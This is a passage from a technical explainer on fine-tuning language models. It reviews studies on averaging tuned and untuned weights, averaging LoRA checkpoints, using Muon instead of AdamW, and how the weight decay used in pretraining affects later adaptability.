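| The same, then averaged | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. Each gain is small for a test of 80 questions, but chance is a less likely explanation when all six scores rise. Hao and colleagues tried several values of $\tau$, and if they chose among them using the same questions, the reported gains are somewhat too high. For Llama-3-8B, averaging also gave a better balance between MT-Bench and tests of general knowledge.

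Ruan and colleagues instead averaged two checkpoints from one LoRA run, taken at epochs 3 and 10. The averaged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, compared with 75.6% for epoch 3 and 76.4% for epoch 10. On the six less familiar tests, where the later checkpoint did worse than the earlier one, the averaged model's mean score was 61.4%, compared with 60.2% for epoch 3 and 58.1% for epoch 10.

These experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and Ruan and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples, so the results are weak evidence about a tiny model trained on a few hundred. Averaging is still easy to try, because it needs no further training and a developer can score ten values of $\tau$ on validation data in minutes. Including $\tau = 0$, the untuned model, provides a fallback, since it will usually score best if tuning has only done harm.

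### The optimiser and the starting model

Changing the optimiser may preserve more general ability at the same loss. Muon, an alternative to AdamW, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in all its directions. O'Neill and colleagues used both optimisers to fully fine-tune Qwen3-8B for one epoch on each of their four tasks. Judged quality was about the same, but the Muon models scored higher on IFEval every time, by 0.09 on average. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and loss rose quickly at higher rates. The result is promising, but the comparison had only one checkpoint per task and no smaller models, so it isn't enough reason to switch.

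How a model was pretrained also affects how well it performs after tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights at different strengths of weight decay (the usual strength is 0.1), then tuned them on 12 tasks. After tuning, models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight did best on the reasoning tasks when the strength was 1.0, and a model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight did best at 0.3.

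Some of the models that performed better after tuning had higher pretraining loss. In the 1-billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71, or perplexity by about 10%, yet the model scored noticeably higher after tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger decay simplifies the model's attention matrices and reduces overfitting to its pretraining data, which may make it easier to adapt.

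The smallest of these models is close to the sizes at which Nair and Tao saw harm, but the experiment measured how well models learned, not whether any fell below its untuned score. The best weight decay strength also fell as pretraining got longer, and SmolLM2-135M had about 100 times as many pretraining tokens per weight as the longest-trained model in the experiment. A developer can't change the weight decay used to pretrain a published model. It makes sense to tune several small models briefly before choosing one, because the best untuned model may not be the best after tuning.
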